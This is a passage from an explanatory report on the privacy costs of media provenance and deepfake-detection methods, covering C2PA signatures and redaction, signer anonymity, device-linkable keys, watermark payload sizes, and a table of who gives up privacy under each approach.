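C2PA describes its standard as opt-in and designed to meet privacy requirements. Since its first version, the standard has allowed people to sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and to redact assertions (WITNESS, 2022). Because the signature covers only hashes of the assertions, a later program can remove an assertion that contains a name, and record the removal, without invalidating the older signature. Copies shared before the removal still contain the name. Software makers can override both safeguards in practice, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

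The signing certificate is harder to hide. In *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), the cryptographer Christian Paquin considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The photographer wants to show the agency's name but not their own, and the agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, in case a court or government orders it to. C2PA's current certificates don't allow this, because the issuer can link a signature to the signer it certified. Paquin reports that early prototypes of a compatible cryptographic fix look practical but need more experiments.

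If a camera signs several pictures with the same key, anyone can also see that they came from the same device. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using each key for only one picture, and Apple's shared signature for Reference Images avoids it too. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) goes further by proposing a registry that stores only hashes of pictures and approximate times, without identifying the device or photographer. The paper acknowledges that a version with a lookup service would still leave some data that an insider could use to make connections.

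Privacy protections such as unlinkable signatures make misuse harder to trace. After the Z6III flaw, for example, unlinkable signatures would have kept investigators from linking fraudulent pictures to particular cameras. A newspaper that checks its own staff's pictures may reasonably prefer traceable keys, but a person filming the police needs keys that can't be traced.

When social platforms strip provenance records from files, they frustrate viewers who want those records but accidentally protect people who don't know what their files contain. California's ban on stripping will reduce that protection. The law limits the damage by distinguishing data about the system from personal data, and it bans stripping only data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. Platforms will have to separate the two correctly in billions of files.

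Watermarks raise a similar privacy problem, even though they hold less data than metadata. A 33-bit payload can give every person on Earth a different number, and the version of SynthID for outside partners carries 136 bits. A company could therefore mark each picture with the account that generated it, and the mark would survive in a screenshot even after all names were gone from the metadata.

### Who bears the cost

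The same privacy loss can be a fair price for one person and an imposition on another, so it helps to separate those who choose it from those who don't:

| Approach | Who gives something up knowingly | Who may lose privacy without agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact detection | Nobody | People whose recordings are in the training data |
| Likeness matching | The enrolled person | Everyone whose face or voice is in an upload |
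| POI authentication | The protected person, if they supply recordings | A public figure, if someone else builds the reference set |
| Signed provenance | A creator who chooses to sign | A creator who doesn't know what the record contains, and viewers who look it up |
| Watermarking | Users who know about the mark | Users whose account the mark identifies |

Artifact detection also affects privacy, even though nobody has to enrol. Researchers built several of the standard training collections from YouTube interviews, mostly without the consent of the people in them. Some artifact detectors, such as Norman and Farid's, also process face-recognition data. But artifact detection does more harm through its errors, which hurt honest uploaders when a platform labels or removes their real videos.

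POI authentication doesn't require searching other people's uploads, because an investigator runs it on a clip that is already in question. If the reference set is made from public speeches, a politician doesn't have to enroll, but somebody can also model how they talk and move without asking them. The same kind of model that a fact-checker would use to test a video might help a forger make a better fake.

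Likeness matching distributes privacy losses and benefits the least evenly. A celebrity gives up little that isn't already public and gets a search of every new upload. A private victim of sexual deepfakes has to send identity documents and face recordings to each platform, and the matching doesn't find fakes that circulate elsewhere. On YouTube, children fare worst. The platform scans their faces to protect adults but doesn't let them enrol until they are 18, so a 16-year-old has to find any fakes her classmates have made of her without its help.
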